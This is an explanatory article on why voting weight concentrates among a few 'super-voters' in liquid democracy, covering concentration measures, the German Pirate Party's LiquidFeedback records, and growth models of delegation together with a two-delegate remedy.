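# Why voting weight concentrates on a few people in liquid democracy

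## How delegated votes add up, and how concentration is measured

In liquid democracy, each member of a group decides on each issue whether to vote directly or delegate their vote to another member. The recipient can cast that vote or pass it on along with their own. The system falls between direct democracy, where everybody votes on everything, and representative democracy, where a few elected people vote for the rest. Political parties and blockchain organisations have both used it. Critics worry most that a few people will accumulate many votes, as the "super-voters" of the German Pirate Party did.

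*The Origins of Liquid Democracy* (Behrens, 2017) traces the idea back to 1884, when Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed that election candidates could hand the votes they had received to other candidates. In 1967, Gordon Tullock suggested that citizens could either vote on bills themselves or choose a representative who would carry one vote for each supporter. *A program for direct and proxy voting in the legislative process* (Miller, 1969) added that citizens could take their votes back at any moment. None of the three described voters passing on votes delegated to them, which Behrens first finds in a proposal by Bryan Ford from about 2002. This addition matters for concentration because without it, nobody could collect more votes than the number of people who had picked them by name.

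### How a vote travels

Take a single issue at the moment when voting closes. Some members have voted directly, and Brill, Delemazure and colleagues (2021), in *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations*, call these the casting voters. A member who has not voted but has named a delegate starts a delegation path, which runs from the member to the delegate, then to whomever the delegate has named, and so on. If the path reaches a casting voter, the member is a delegating voter. If no path from the member gets that far, the member is an isolated voter, and the vote drops out of the count. (Terminology varies. Casting voters also appear in the literature as "gurus" or "representatives", as Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos, in *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, note in their survey of the field.)

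A member becomes isolated if the person at the end of their delegation path neither votes nor names a delegate. Some designs guard against this by letting members list several possible delegates in order of preference. The system then needs a delegation rule to pick one path for each voter. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) adds a fallback ballot, which counts only if all of a member's chosen delegates fail.

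Members can also take their votes back. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (Grossi and Nitsche, 2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this on LiquidFeedback, the software that the Pirate Party used. Members can deliberately end a delegation, which is called recall, or they can vote on an issue themselves, which automatically suspends the delegation only for that vote. They can also name one delegate for all matters and a different one for a policy area or a single issue, and the most specific choice applies. A person's weight can therefore differ from one issue to the next.

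One argument for onward delegation, which Behrens quotes from James Green-Armytage, is that it can carry votes to better-informed people. Few voters know somebody who has read every version of a trade bill, but a chain of delegates might lead to one. Another argument is that onward delegation keeps delegates accountable, since every link in a path joins two people who chose to be linked, and each delegator can withdraw. However, Brill, Delemazure and their co-authors observe that trust may not carry over from one link to the next. A voter may trust a neighbour's judgement without trusting that neighbour's judgement of other people.

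### Ten voters

Every member starts with one vote. Gölz, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy*, define a member's weight as 1 plus the weights of those who delegate to them:

w(n) = 1 + Σ w(m), where the sum runs over every member m who delegates directly to n.

Since the definition refers back to itself, the calculation has to begin with members to whom nobody delegates, and work inward from there.

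Suppose there are ten voters, and only A, B and C cast votes. D, E and F delegate to A, G delegates to D, and H delegates to G. I delegates to B, and J delegates to I. Nobody delegates to H, so H has weight 1, which gives G a weight of 2 and D a weight of 3. E and F have weight 1 each, so A's weight is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. Likewise, J has weight 1, I has 2 and B has 3, while C has only C's own vote. The casting voters' weights, 6, 3 and 1, add up to ten because delegation transfers votes without creating new ones. D's and G's weights are not added separately because A casts those votes.

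Only three people chose A. G and H chose somebody else and may never have heard of A. A count of direct delegations (indegree, in network terms) would give A a score of 3 and B, D, G and I a score of 1 each, even though B casts three votes and D, G and I cast none.

The weights can also change a lot when one member changes their mind. If D decides to vote, the votes of G and H stop at D. A's weight, the largest, halves from 6 to 3, while D has 3, B still has 3 and C has 1.

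Now suppose instead that A does not vote and delegates to H. This creates a delegation cycle from A to H to G to D and back to A. On one reading, a person who delegates cannot also vote, so nobody in the cycle casts a ballot. Six votes are lost, the four in the cycle and those of E and F, whose paths lead into it. B's weight is still 3, but that is now three of only four votes counted.

Much of the academic literature treats cycles as a waste of votes and looks for rules to remove them. LiquidFeedback's developers disagree, because on their platform a delegation is a standing default that applies only when its owner does not vote. A loop therefore breaks as soon as one of its members votes. If D votes, the other five votes all flow to D, who casts six. If A then votes as well, A takes back three of them (A's own, E's and F's), and each casts three. The loop's votes are wasted only if none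 of its four members votes. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) gives the developers' view some theoretical support. In its model, members do not know who will vote and want a representative whose views are close to their own. Under mild assumptions, any stable pattern of delegation that links members together contains cycles. Whether a cycle wastes votes therefore depends largely on the platform. It does in a one-off election with fixed roles, but where the same delegations apply to a long series of decisions, a cycle may keep members' votes from being lost when they forget to vote.

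### Weight and power

In the original example, A holds six of the ten votes and so decides every majority vote, even if B and C both vote the other way. A therefore has all of the power, with only twice B's weight.

Voters' power can be out of proportion to their weight in less lopsided cases too. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) considers three voters with weights 5, 4 and 1. If a proposal needs more than half of the votes to pass, it needs support from the voter with weight 5 and either of the others. The voter with weight 4 therefore has exactly as much power as the voter with weight 1.

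Two standard indices measure this. A person's Banzhaf index is the fraction of the possible groups containing them that would win with them and lose without them. With weights 5, 4 and 1, the values are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 (analysts usually rescale them to add up to 1). The Shapley index assumes that voters join a group one at a time, and is the fraction of all possible orders in which a given person's arrival turns a losing group into a winning one. For the same weights, the values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. In the ten-voter example, both indices are 1 for A and 0 for B and C.

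Both indices assume that a yes and a no are equally likely beforehand, which may not hold in real electorates. They also describe only what a voter could do. Kling and his co-authors therefore separate potential power from exercised power. A voter has potential power if they had enough weight to settle a particular vote, and exercised power if the result would have been different without their votes. If A, B and C all vote yes, A had the potential to block the proposal but exercised no power, since the proposal would have passed by four votes to none without A.

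These calculations require knowing who has voted. In *Power in Liquid Democracy*, Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues (2026) propose expected voting weight, the average weight a member would cast if everyone had some probability of voting directly.

### Measures of concentration

Most measures of concentration start from weight, which is easier to observe than power. The simplest is the largest weight share, the heaviest casting voter's weight divided by the total number of votes. For A it is 0.6. Gölz and his co-authors try to minimize the heaviest voter's weight, partly because people who complain about super-voters tend to complain about particular individuals. They acknowledge that different worries about super-voters call for different metrics, and that people often don't define the metric.

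The largest share is a limited measure because it reflects only one person's weight. It is 0.6 whether A faces a single rival with four votes or four people with one vote each. It also depends on the denominator. Brill, Delemazure and their co-authors leave isolated voters out of the total, so in the version where A's loop wastes six votes, B's share is 0.75. Dividing by all ten members' votes would give 0.3.

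The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, reflects the whole distribution. It is the average difference between two people's holdings, taken over all pairs (counting each person paired with themselves), divided by twice the mean holding. Equal holdings give 0, and the maximum for n people is (n − 1)/n, when one person has everything. The result depends on which people and which holdings are counted. In the example, the coefficient is 0.33 among the three casting voters, but 0.80 across all ten members if the seven delegating voters are counted as casting nothing. Li and Pournaras report both versions. Kling and his co-authors compute theirs on direct delegations, which gives 0.61 in the example. All three figures correctly describe the same ten people, so Gini coefficients from different studies cannot be compared without checking which people and holdings each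 one covers.

Li and Pournaras also use the effective number of delegates, here the effective number of casting voters. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weight shares. In the example, the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46, so the effective number is 1/0.46, or about 2.2. The votes are about as concentrated as if slightly more than two people held equal shares. The sum of squares is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of how far a few firms dominate a market.

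The effective number is easy to interpret, but it doesn't account for the majority threshold. In the example, only A matters, although an effective number of 2.2 suggests that at least two people do. The table compares the example with three other ways to distribute ten votes.

| Weights of the casting voters | Largest share | Gini, casting voters | Gini, all ten members | Effective number | Does one person decide alone? |
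|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 2.2 | Yes |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 2.0 | No |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Ten voters with 1 each | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | No |

Almost every measure in the table can be misleading when two people hold equal shares of the votes. Among casting voters, this even split has a Gini coefficient of 0, the same as full direct democracy, although eight members have delegated their votes. Across all ten members, the coefficient is 0.80, the same as in the example, where A can win any vote alone. By the effective number, the even split is the most concentrated of the four cases, but it is one of only two in which nobody can win a vote alone.

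One remedy is to find the smallest number of delegates who together hold more than half of the delegated votes. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026), a study of blockchain organisations, calls this number the governance Nakamoto coefficient and combines it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and the joint share of the largest few delegates. In the ten-voter example the coefficient is 1, which correctly shows that A alone holds a majority. But it would be 1 whether A held 51 or 99 per cent of the votes, even though more members would have to withdraw their delegations in the second case before A lost control.

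Another remedy is to apply the same formulas to voting power instead of weights. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) does this for EU member states, computing the Herfindahl-Hirschman and Gini indices from Shapley values. Computed this way, the Gini index reaches its maximum only when one voter decides everything. For A, B and C, it rises from 0.33 on weights to 0.67 on power, the highest value possible for three voters, and the effective number falls from 2.2 to 1. This approach comes closer to measuring what people fear about super-voters, but it depends on the power index's assumptions about how people vote.

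These figures do not show why D chose A or why G chose D. In a popularity-based network, members tend to choose people who are already prominent, for instance because many others follow them or have delegated to them. In a friendship-based network, members choose among their own contacts and favour the close ones. Closeness can be measured, for example, by the number of friends two people share.

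## The German Pirate Party's platform, 2010 to 2013

The German Pirate Party ran the largest liquid democracy platform of its time. The party began in 2006 as part of an international movement for copyright reform and free access to information. In May 2010 it adopted LiquidFeedback to learn what members thought of proposals, including those for its programme. Kling and colleagues analysed the platform's complete records from 13 August 2010 to 25 November 2013, which cover 13,836 registered users, 499,009 votes and 14,964 delegations.

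### How members used it

Any member could submit a proposal, and others could submit competing ones. If one member proposed cutting carbon emissions by subsidising wind turbines, for example, another could propose subsidising solar fields instead. The software grouped the two as a single issue and filed it under one of 22 subject areas, such as environmental policy. A proposal needed a minimum number of supporters before it went to a vote.

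Members could delegate their votes globally, for one subject area or for one issue. They appeared under pseudonyms, but every vote was public, according to an openDemocracy interview with the developers. Delegators could therefore see how their delegates had used their votes.

At the national level, the results of online votes were only advisory. According to Shareable's *Liquid Democracy*, the party made its official decisions by paper ballot, and a group of members who wanted anonymity blocked attempts to make the online votes binding. Deseriis's *Is Liquid Democracy Compatible with Representative Democracy?* (2022), which draws on interviews with developers, elected Pirates and a national "superdelegate", finds that the party's board also resisted binding votes. A super-voter could therefore sway the party's recommendations but could not commit the party to anything. Members may also have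 delegated their votes more readily because less depended on them.

The number of active users rose strongly after the Berlin branch won 8.9 per cent of the vote in the 2011 state election, but turnout on individual proposals stayed low. The 6,517 proposals on record averaged about 77 votes each. At that level of turnout, a member with a hundred delegated votes could outvote everyone else who voted, unless some of them also held delegations.

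### The quarrel over super-voters

The best-known example of a super-voter is a professor in the party. As Gölz and colleagues recount, *Der Spiegel* wrote that his "vote was like a decree", although he held no party office. Powerful people in ordinary parties usually get their power by winning election to a post, and they keep it for a fixed term. Deseriis argues that this difference was the root of the trouble, because elected leaders and heavily backed delegates each had a claim to speak for the members, and the party never worked out how the two should fit together.

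Some Pirates saw no problem with powerful delegates. Meyer (2012) reports that Ingo Bormuth, a spokesman for the Berlin party, argued that members could reclaim their votes at any time.

Kling and colleagues write that, after a party congress in 2011, members began to question whether the system was democratic, and that many users became inactive. The timing does not quite fit the explanation that super-voters drove people away. The researchers counted users as inactive after 180 days without a login, and the number of active users fell sharply 180 days after the congress. These users had therefore stopped logging in at about the time of the congress, before most of the debate that followed it. Members had been using the platform to prepare proposals for the congress, and many may have left when that work was done.

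The Pirates were also quarrelling about privacy, since public votes put members' political opinions on record. Deseriis describes a general crisis of trust between supporters and opponents of the software, and between branches of the party. The effect of super-voters is hard to separate from these conflicts. The party had shrunk to about 4,000 members by September 2026, and Deutschlandfunk's *Die Piratenpartei* (2026) attributes the party's failure to its own high standards.

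### How unequal the weights were

Kling and colleagues worked out each voter's weight on each issue, adding together the delegations from all three levels. They describe the distribution of these weights as a power law with an exponent of 1.38. In a power law, the number of people with a given weight falls as the weight rises, in a fixed proportion:

number of voters with weight w ∝ 1 / w^1.38

Under this formula, voters become about 24 times rarer with each tenfold increase in weight, because 10^1.38 is about 24. For every 1,000 voters with weight 1, there would be about 42 with weight 10 and about two with weight 100. Heavy voters are rare, but each carries so many votes that those with weights from 10 to 99 would together cast about four times as many votes as those with weights from 1 to 9.

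The formula cannot hold over the whole range. If it did, fewer than a third of voters would have no delegations, and about one in seven would have more than 100. But most voters had none, and only 38 people in the entire voting history had more than 100. The exponent is good evidence that weights were very unequal, but the count of 38, about one in 360 registered users, better shows how rare super-voters were.

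The exponent of 1.38 describes how the votes ended up distributed. It is different from the popularity exponent γ, which measures how strongly people favour delegates who are already popular. Members might have produced the same distribution by favouring popular delegates, by independently choosing the same few competent people, or by passing votes along chains that happened to meet.

### What attracted delegations

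Kling and colleagues conclude that shared political views were not the main reason members delegated their votes. Because votes were public, the researchers could compare how delegators and their delegates had voted before the delegation began. The pairs had given the same answer, yes or no, on 61 per cent of the proposals on which both had voted, compared with 51 per cent for two voters picked at random. The researchers also conclude that delegates could not be expected to vote as their delegators would have done.

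That conclusion is reasonable for the party as a whole, but the comparison cannot include members who delegated before they had voted on anything, and these may be the people who most wanted someone else to vote for them. It also combines all subjects, although a member who delegated only on energy policy might have agreed with the delegate about energy and little else.

Members do not seem to have preferred delegates who often voted yes, either. The 160 users who voted yes every time received 1.05 delegations each, compared with an average of 1.48. People who later collected many delegations had not previously approved more proposals than others.

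Activity made a clearer difference. The median voter took part in 8 votes, compared with 42 for members who had delegated at least once and 64 for those who had received a delegation. Delegates were therefore more active even than other members engaged enough to use the delegation system.

This fits the idea that prominence attracts votes, since someone who votes on everything is likely to be well known on the platform. But there are at least three other explanations. Members may have chosen active delegates, even obscure ones, because a vote delegated to someone who rarely votes may be lost. Members who joined early had more time to vote and to collect delegations. The activity figures also include the time after people became delegates, so some may have voted more often because others were relying on them.

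A better test would compare the number of delegations each newly chosen person already had with the numbers held at that moment by other active members who could have been chosen. The records contain the dates needed for this, but Kling and colleagues do not report such a test. Even this test would not show why members delegated, since the platform did not ask them, and pseudonymous accounts do not reveal who was a friend, a local organiser or a frequent guest on television.

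### A network that changed shape

The strongest evidence for a shift towards popular delegates is the way the network changed over time. Kling and colleagues tracked several of its features and found that:

- The Gini coefficient of direct delegations rose, so delegations became more unequally spread.
- Reciprocity fell. This is the share of delegations that the recipient returns, as when one member delegates to another on transport and the other delegates back on education.
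- Clustering fell. This is the chance that two people linked to the same member also have a link to each other, as friends of friends often do.
- The largest connected group of members grew.

The researchers interpreted these changes as a shift from small circles of people who delegated to each other to a network in which ordinary members delegated to super-voters who did not delegate back. In the terms used earlier, a friendship-based network had begun to resemble a popularity-based one.

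Some of the fall in clustering would probably have happened anyway. As a network grows, any two members are less likely to know each other, so clustering tends to fall unless members keep adding links within their own circles. The platform also took in many newcomers after the Berlin election. They could not have had the founders' ties, and may have picked well-known delegates because they knew nobody else. If so, the change came from who was joining, and established members may have gone on choosing their friends. The pattern still influenced later work, including a growth model by Gölz and colleagues in which newcomers tend to choose members who already have many delegations.

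### Power on paper and power in use

To find out what super-voters could do with their weight, Kling and colleagues compared theoretical power, as measured by the Banzhaf and Shapley indices, with potential and exercised power in the voting records. The Banzhaf index assumes that each voter has an independent chance of voting yes. The Shapley index assumes that all voters have the same chance of voting yes on a given proposal, as if they all agreed on how good it is. Both indices treat every chance from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely.

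On average, the Pirates approved about 71 per cent of proposals, perhaps because weak ones failed to gather enough supporters to reach a vote. Proposals typically needed a half or two-thirds of the votes to pass, so many results fell close to the higher threshold, where a delegate with a moderately large voting weight could change the outcome. Neither index accounted for this lean towards yes, so both underestimated delegates' power. The researchers built new versions with a realistic lean and measured how far each index differed from the average potential power at weights from 1 to 100.

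| Index | Chance of voting yes | Likely values of that chance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | Separate for each voter | All equally likely | 1.32 |
| Shapley | Shared by all voters | All equally likely | 0.90 |
| Beta | Separate for each voter | Mostly high, as observed | 2.22 |
| Beta2 | Shared by all voters | Mostly high, as observed | 0.63 |

Accounting for the lean towards yes improved the prediction only when the model also gave all members the same chance of approving a given proposal. Most members evidently liked the same proposals, so a delegate's power depended on how divided the others were as well as on the delegate's own weight.

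Potential power grew roughly in line with weight. Exercised power, which counts only the results that would have been different without the delegate's votes, grew much more slowly. On average, powerful users reversed the result in about one in three of the votes where they could have. Kling and colleagues take this as a sign that super-voters used their power wisely. But when a delegate has potential power, their vote decides whether the proposal passes, so they reverse the others' decision every time they disagree with it. A delegate who voted by coin toss would do that half the time. One in three is better than that, but it still means that powerful delegates often overrode the other voters when they could.

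Without any of the delegated votes, 84.9 per cent of results would have been the same. The remaining 15.1 per cent is roughly 980 proposals, if the calculation covers all 6,517. The study compares this with direct democracy, but its calculation only deletes the delegated votes. In a direct democracy, some of the delegators would have voted themselves, and how they would have voted is unknown.

### Did siding with the majority answer the complaint?

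Super-voters agreed with the majority more often than ordinary members did, even when Kling and colleagues excluded delegated votes in calculating the majority. They also became more likely to approve proposals as they gained weight. In a statistical model fitted to the data, the chance of a yes vote was 69 per cent for a voter with weight 1 and 76 per cent for one with weight 100. The researchers suspect social pressure, since a heavy delegate who votes no in public may defeat a proposal alone and be held responsible.

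The researchers also credit delegates with helping the platform continue to pass proposals. Members grew more critical with experience, and their approval rate fell from about 80 per cent on their first votes to below 50 per cent after many. If everyone had voted that way, hardly any proposal would have reached a two-thirds majority. When the researchers included the votes that delegates cast for others, the approval rate settled at about 70 per cent. Whether this is a benefit depends on the proposals. An experienced member might complain that proposals were passing on the votes of absent people when those present had good reason to reject them.

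The complaint in the *Spiegel* report was about the professor's ability to decide, and a record of agreeing with others does not remove that ability. Kling and colleagues themselves warn that there is no reason to assume super-voters will keep behaving as they have. Gölz and colleagues add that super-voters are attractive targets for bribery, and that a few of them could find it easier to strike deals in private than to win over the membership. Delegators might withdraw their votes when they found out, but this could be too late to prevent the damage.

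A count of final votes would also miss some kinds of influence. A respected delegate may have persuaded the majority during the discussion and then voted with it, and in the data the delegate would look like someone who had deferred to the majority. On LiquidFeedback, delegations also counted while proposals were gathering support, so a super-voter could help decide which proposals members would vote on.

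The evidence is weakest for the super-voters who caused the quarrel. Only 38 users had more than 100 delegations, and Kling and colleagues left them out of their graphs because statistics on so few people would be unreliable. The curves showing that exercised power was lower than potential power therefore describe moderately heavy delegates much better than they describe someone like the professor. The data also come from a single party that was unusually enthusiastic about software and whose votes were mostly advisory. Super-voters might show less restraint where a vote releases money or binds a government.

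Bormuth's defence is that members can always take their votes back. LiquidFeedback's developers make a related objection to the study's measures of power, arguing that a delegator who can vote at any time has not really given power away. Kling and colleagues also suggest that the threat of losing delegations helped keep super-voters responsible. Their data include delegations that members withdrew, but they do not report whether members did so after a delegate voted against their wishes. It is therefore hard to tell whether delegators controlled the super-voters or whether the super-voters just agreed with most of the party at the time.

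## A growth model in which newcomers delegate to earlier members

The Pirate Party's records show how unequal voting weights became, but not which delegation habits caused the inequality. Gölz and colleagues could not study those records because the party's data privacy officer was unable to share them. Instead, they assumed a simple rule for how people might delegate and worked out where the votes would end up. Their model cannot establish how the Pirates delegated, but it shows that super-voters can emerge even if no member favours popular delegates.

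### The rules

The group begins with one member, who votes. Others join one at a time. Each newcomer delegates with probability d and otherwise votes directly. Those who delegate pick k earlier members at random, and in ordinary liquid democracy k is 1. The chance of picking a particular member j depends on how many people have already picked j:

chance of picking j ∝ (direct delegations to j + 1)^γ

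The added 1 gives members without delegations a chance of being chosen. The popularity exponent γ sets how strongly newcomers favour people whom others have chosen. Suppose one member has nine direct delegations and another has none. If γ is 0, a newcomer is equally likely to pick either. If γ is 1, the newcomer is 10 times as likely to pick the popular member, and if γ is 2, 100 times. The case γ = 1 is a standard model of network growth called preferential attachment. Gölz and colleagues call their version the preferential delegation model.

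The formula counts direct delegations, not voting weight. A member who has delegated their own vote can therefore still attract delegations, and passes every vote they receive on to their own delegate.

### Two self-reinforcing processes

In the earlier example with ten voters, A casts six votes, B three and C one. An eleventh member now joins and delegates. If γ is 0, the newcomer is equally likely to pick any of the ten. Six of them (A, D, E, F, G and H) have delegation paths that end at A, so A gets the newcomer's vote with probability 0.6. If that happens, seven of the eleven members lead to A, and the probability that A also gets the next delegated vote rises to about 0.64.

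Nobody in this example prefers A. The members whose delegation paths end at the same casting voter form a tree, and newcomers are more likely to join a large tree because it has more members they can delegate to. The process depends on members being able to pass on the votes delegated to them.

Popularity has a separate effect when γ is above 0. Member A has three direct delegations; members B, D, G and I have one each; and the other five have none. The table gives the chance that the eleventh member's vote reaches each casting voter.

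| Popularity exponent γ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

A gains from being popular and from the popularity of D and G, who pass their votes on to A. C loses the most because no one delegates to C.

### How fast the first voter's weight grows

The effect of tree size is easiest to see with popularity switched off, so let γ be 0 and let each delegator pick one person. Write E(t) for the expected weight of the first member once the group has t members. At the start, E(1) = 1. If the first member's weight is w when there are t members, then w of the t lead to the first member. The next newcomer delegates with probability d and picks one of those w with probability w/t, so the first member's weight rises by 1 with probability d × w/t. Averaging over everything that might have happened so far gives

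E(t + 1) = (1 + d/t) × E(t).

If half of newcomers delegate, the expected weight goes from 1 to 1.5, then to 1.875, then to about 2.19. Multiplying all the factors together gives the exact solution:

E(t) = Γ(t + d) / (Γ(1 + d) × Γ(t))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. When t is large, the formula is very close to t^d / Γ(1 + d). The divisor lies between 0.88 and 1 for every d between 0 and 1, so the first voter's expected weight grows roughly as t^d. Doubling the membership multiplies that weight by about 2^d.

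With 10,000 members and d = 0.5, this comes to 100 / 0.886, or about 113 votes. With d = 0.9, it comes to 3,981 / 0.962, or about 4,140 votes. By comparison, the average casting voter has a weight of about 2 in the first group, because half the members vote directly, and about 10 in the second, because a tenth do.

| Members | First voter's expected weight, d = 0.5 | Share of all votes | First voter's expected weight, d = 0.9 | Share of all votes |
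|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 11% | 66 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 113 | 1.1% | 4,140 | 41% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,128 | 0.11% | 261,000 | 26% |

The first voter's weight keeps growing, but their share of the total shrinks because the membership grows faster than their tree. Whether concentration gets worse as the group expands therefore depends on the measure. The first voter's weight keeps growing relative to that of the average casting voter, which stays about the same. However, the first voter becomes less able to win votes alone. At d = 0.9, this decline is so slow that a group of a million would still have reason to worry.

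The first voter may not have the most weight, but the largest share held by any voter also shrinks. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) proves this for every d below 1. The paper mainly studies whether delegation leads to correct decisions, but answering that required finding out how much weight one voter can accumulate.

The average of t^d could also come from a few groups in which the first member collects very many votes, while in most groups that member collects few. Gölz and colleagues give a second proof, which shows that the largest weight grows like a power of t in nearly every group. They track roughly the first log t members as the group repeatedly doubles in size. In each doubling, the total size of these members' trees almost certainly grows by a factor of at least 1 + d/4. After enough doublings, these members jointly hold a great many votes,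 and since there are so few of them, at least one must have a very large weight. The exponent this guarantees is much smaller than d (roughly 0.17 when d is 0.5).

### An advantage for those who came first

In this version of the model, members become super-voters by joining early. Halpern and colleagues calculate that in a large group of t members, someone who arrives in position s and votes directly has an expected weight close to (t/s)^d. Among 10,000 members with d = 0.5, the tenth to arrive can expect about 32 votes, the hundredth 10 and the thousandth about 3. All three may be equally competent and well known, but the earlier members have had longer to gain delegators, who in turn attract delegators of their own.

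Halpern and colleagues point out that the model with γ = 0 and one delegate each is a process Herbert Simon had already introduced, and it produces a power law. The formula for arrival times implies that the number of casting voters with weight w falls roughly like 1/w^(1 + 1/d). Gölz and colleagues cite the power-law pattern in the Pirates' weights as a reason for building popularity into their model, but such a pattern can appear without it. The γ = 0 model resembles the Pirates' data only in general shape, because its exponent is always above 2, while the one fitted to the Pirates' weights was 1.38.

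### Adding popularity

At γ = 1, popularity matters less than one might expect. Gölz and colleagues consider a small variant of the rule, in which casting voters get 2 added to their direct delegations instead of 1, as if each had also delegated to themselves. Picking a delegate is then equivalent to choosing any member at random and tossing a coin to decide whether to stay with that member or move one step along their delegation path. Both people belong to the same tree, so the vote reaches the same casting voter as at γ = 0. In the ten-voter example, A's chance returns to exactly 0.6. Newcomers are more likely to pick well-known people, but each tree's chance of receiving the vote is the same as at γ = 0, so the t^d result still holds.

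Under the original rule, large trees attract more newcomers per vote. A tree of weight w contains w − 1 direct delegations, so its members' combined pull on newcomers is 2w − 1. That is nearly 2 per vote for a large tree and 1 for a casting voter without delegators. As a result, the weight of a large tree grows like t to the power 2d/(1 + d) instead of d, so its share of all votes shrinks more slowly. If half of newcomers delegate, the exponent rises from 0.5 to about 0.67.

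At γ = 2, by contrast, once one member is far enough ahead, almost every later delegator chooses that member. For simplicity, suppose one member of a group of 1,000 has 300 direct delegations and nobody else has any. At γ = 1, the leader's pull is 301 against 999 for everyone else combined, so the next delegator picks the leader with probability 0.23. At γ = 2, the leader's pull is 301 squared, or 90,601, while the others' combined pull is still 999, so the probability rises to 0.99.

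The simulations support this. Gölz and colleagues averaged the heaviest voter's weight over 100 runs with γ = 2 and d = 0.5, and the curve was hardly distinguishable from d × t. One voter held about half of all the votes, which is nearly every delegated vote, and this share does not shrink as the group grows. Long chains also become rare, because most people delegate directly to the leader. Gölz and colleagues see a similarity to how the Pirates' network changed over time, though they call such extreme concentration "wildly unrealistic".

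### Naming two delegates instead of one

Gölz and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves members free to delegate to whomever they like. A delegator may name two people they trust. The system follows the delegation path from each to a casting voter and gives the vote to whichever casting voter has less weight.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if γ = 0 and every delegator names two people, the largest weight in a group of t members is almost certainly log₂(log t) plus a bounded amount. The log₂(log t) term is about 3.2 for 10,000 members and 3.8 for a million. If each delegator named only one person and d = 0.5, the first voter's expected weight would rise from 113 to 1,128 over the same range.

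Two names are enough because a heavy voter gains only when both lead to heavy voters. If voters above a certain weight hold a tenth of all votes, one random name leads to one of them a tenth of the time, but two independent names both do so only one time in a hundred. This squaring repeats at every step up in weight. In a large group, the share of votes held by voters of weight w or more is less than w times the square of the share held by those of weight w − 1 or more. If voters with weight 9 or more hold a thousandth of the votes, those with weight 10 or more hold less than one vote in 100,000. Those with weight 11 or more hold about one in a billion at most, so a group of 10,000 would be very unlikely to contain one.

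Computer scientists knew this effect from spreading work across servers and call it the power of two choices. A third or fourth option adds little beyond the second, and the simulations confirm this for delegation at γ = 1.

Asking for two names helps only if the system compares the weights of the two people named. If it chose between them by coin toss, nothing would improve at γ = 0, since choosing at random between two randomly picked people is the same as picking one person at random. For higher values of γ, a coin toss does slightly worse than asking for a single name, because the unused names still make popular people look more popular. In the simulations at γ = 1, the coin toss already did badly in groups of 100.

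Handling members one by one as they arrive may miss a better solution for the group as a whole. Finding the best solution is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case. Standard optimisation software still solved the simulated cases, and the one-by-one rule came close to the optimum. The optimiser had to count as many votes as possible before evening out the weights, because otherwise it could have reduced a super-voter's weight by discarding votes. Gölz and colleagues also tried splitting each vote between the two delegates, but this barely lowered the largest weight. They prefer to keep votes whole so that every delegator has one identifiable person to hold to account.

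### Where the remedy stops working

The proof covers only γ = 0. For larger values, the evidence comes from simulations of 5,000 members, in which the advantage of naming two people stayed nearly as large up to γ = 1 but disappeared by γ = 2. At that point, about 99 per cent of delegators named the same person twice, and nearly all of those named the voter with the most weight, so the system had no alternative delegate to choose for them.

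For some values of γ above 1, letting delegators give two names concentrated voting weight more than letting them give one. Each delegator adds two direct delegations to the tallies instead of one, so the tallies rise faster and one person gets far ahead sooner. In one of these simulations, 87.7 per cent of delegators gave the same name twice.

A platform could refuse duplicate names, but this would not make people trust a second person. For a similar reason, Gölz and colleagues recommend keeping the second name voluntary. If it were required, members might fill the space with a celebrity who was unlikely to receive the vote. In simulations with γ = 1 and d = 0.5, most of the benefit remained when only some delegators gave two names.

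We don't know whether enough people would name two delegates. Gölz and colleagues raise this question in the 2021 journal version of the paper, and also ask how much trust in the eventual delegate a group should give up to limit super-voters. Neither question can be answered with the model, because it treats both names as equally good. A member who strongly prefers one delegate has a reason to name only that one, and the delegates whom many people strongly prefer are likely to be the ones with a lot of voting weight.

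Members might also suspect the software of steering votes towards a particular result. Gölz and colleagues suggest that everyone first either name delegates or register to vote in person, and that the system assign the delegated votes before anyone casts a ballot. A delegator who disliked the assignment could still vote directly.

### How much depends on the order of arrival

Gölz and colleagues consider the rule that people delegate only to earlier members the model's biggest departure from reality. They defend it by arguing that most delegations probably do go to people with more experience on the platform. They add that the model can also order members by competence instead of arrival. If members delegate only to people more competent than themselves, they can be treated as if they joined in order from most to least competent, and the mathematics stays the same.

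The results at γ = 0 depend on some such order. Halpern and colleagues also study a group in which anyone may delegate to anyone, again picking at random. The largest weight then grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of members, instead of a power of it. If a share d of the members delegate, each member receives d direct delegations on average, each of those delegators receives d more, and so on. The average tree therefore has about 1/(1 − d) members, or 2 if half of the members delegate. Trees tend to stop growing while they are small, and nobody has a head start that would keep theirs growing. The result holds even if people favor competent delegates, provided that this preference is moderate and does not strengthen as a delegate gains delegations.

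Real platforms probably lie between the two. Early members can build up trees when people leave their delegations unchanged for years, as the growth model assumes, but the date of joining should matter much less when everybody chooses afresh for each decision. The model also omits members who leave, withdraw a delegation or start voting after they have delegated, and any of these could break up a large tree.

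The order of arrival also rules out cycles, since delegations that always go to earlier members can never lead back to where they started. Leaving out cycles seems less serious. In the random groups that Halpern and colleagues study, cycles can form, but very few members end up in them. The optimisation method of Gölz and colleagues can also handle cycles, although votes are lost if none of the delegators' options leads out of the cycle.

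### The missing measurement

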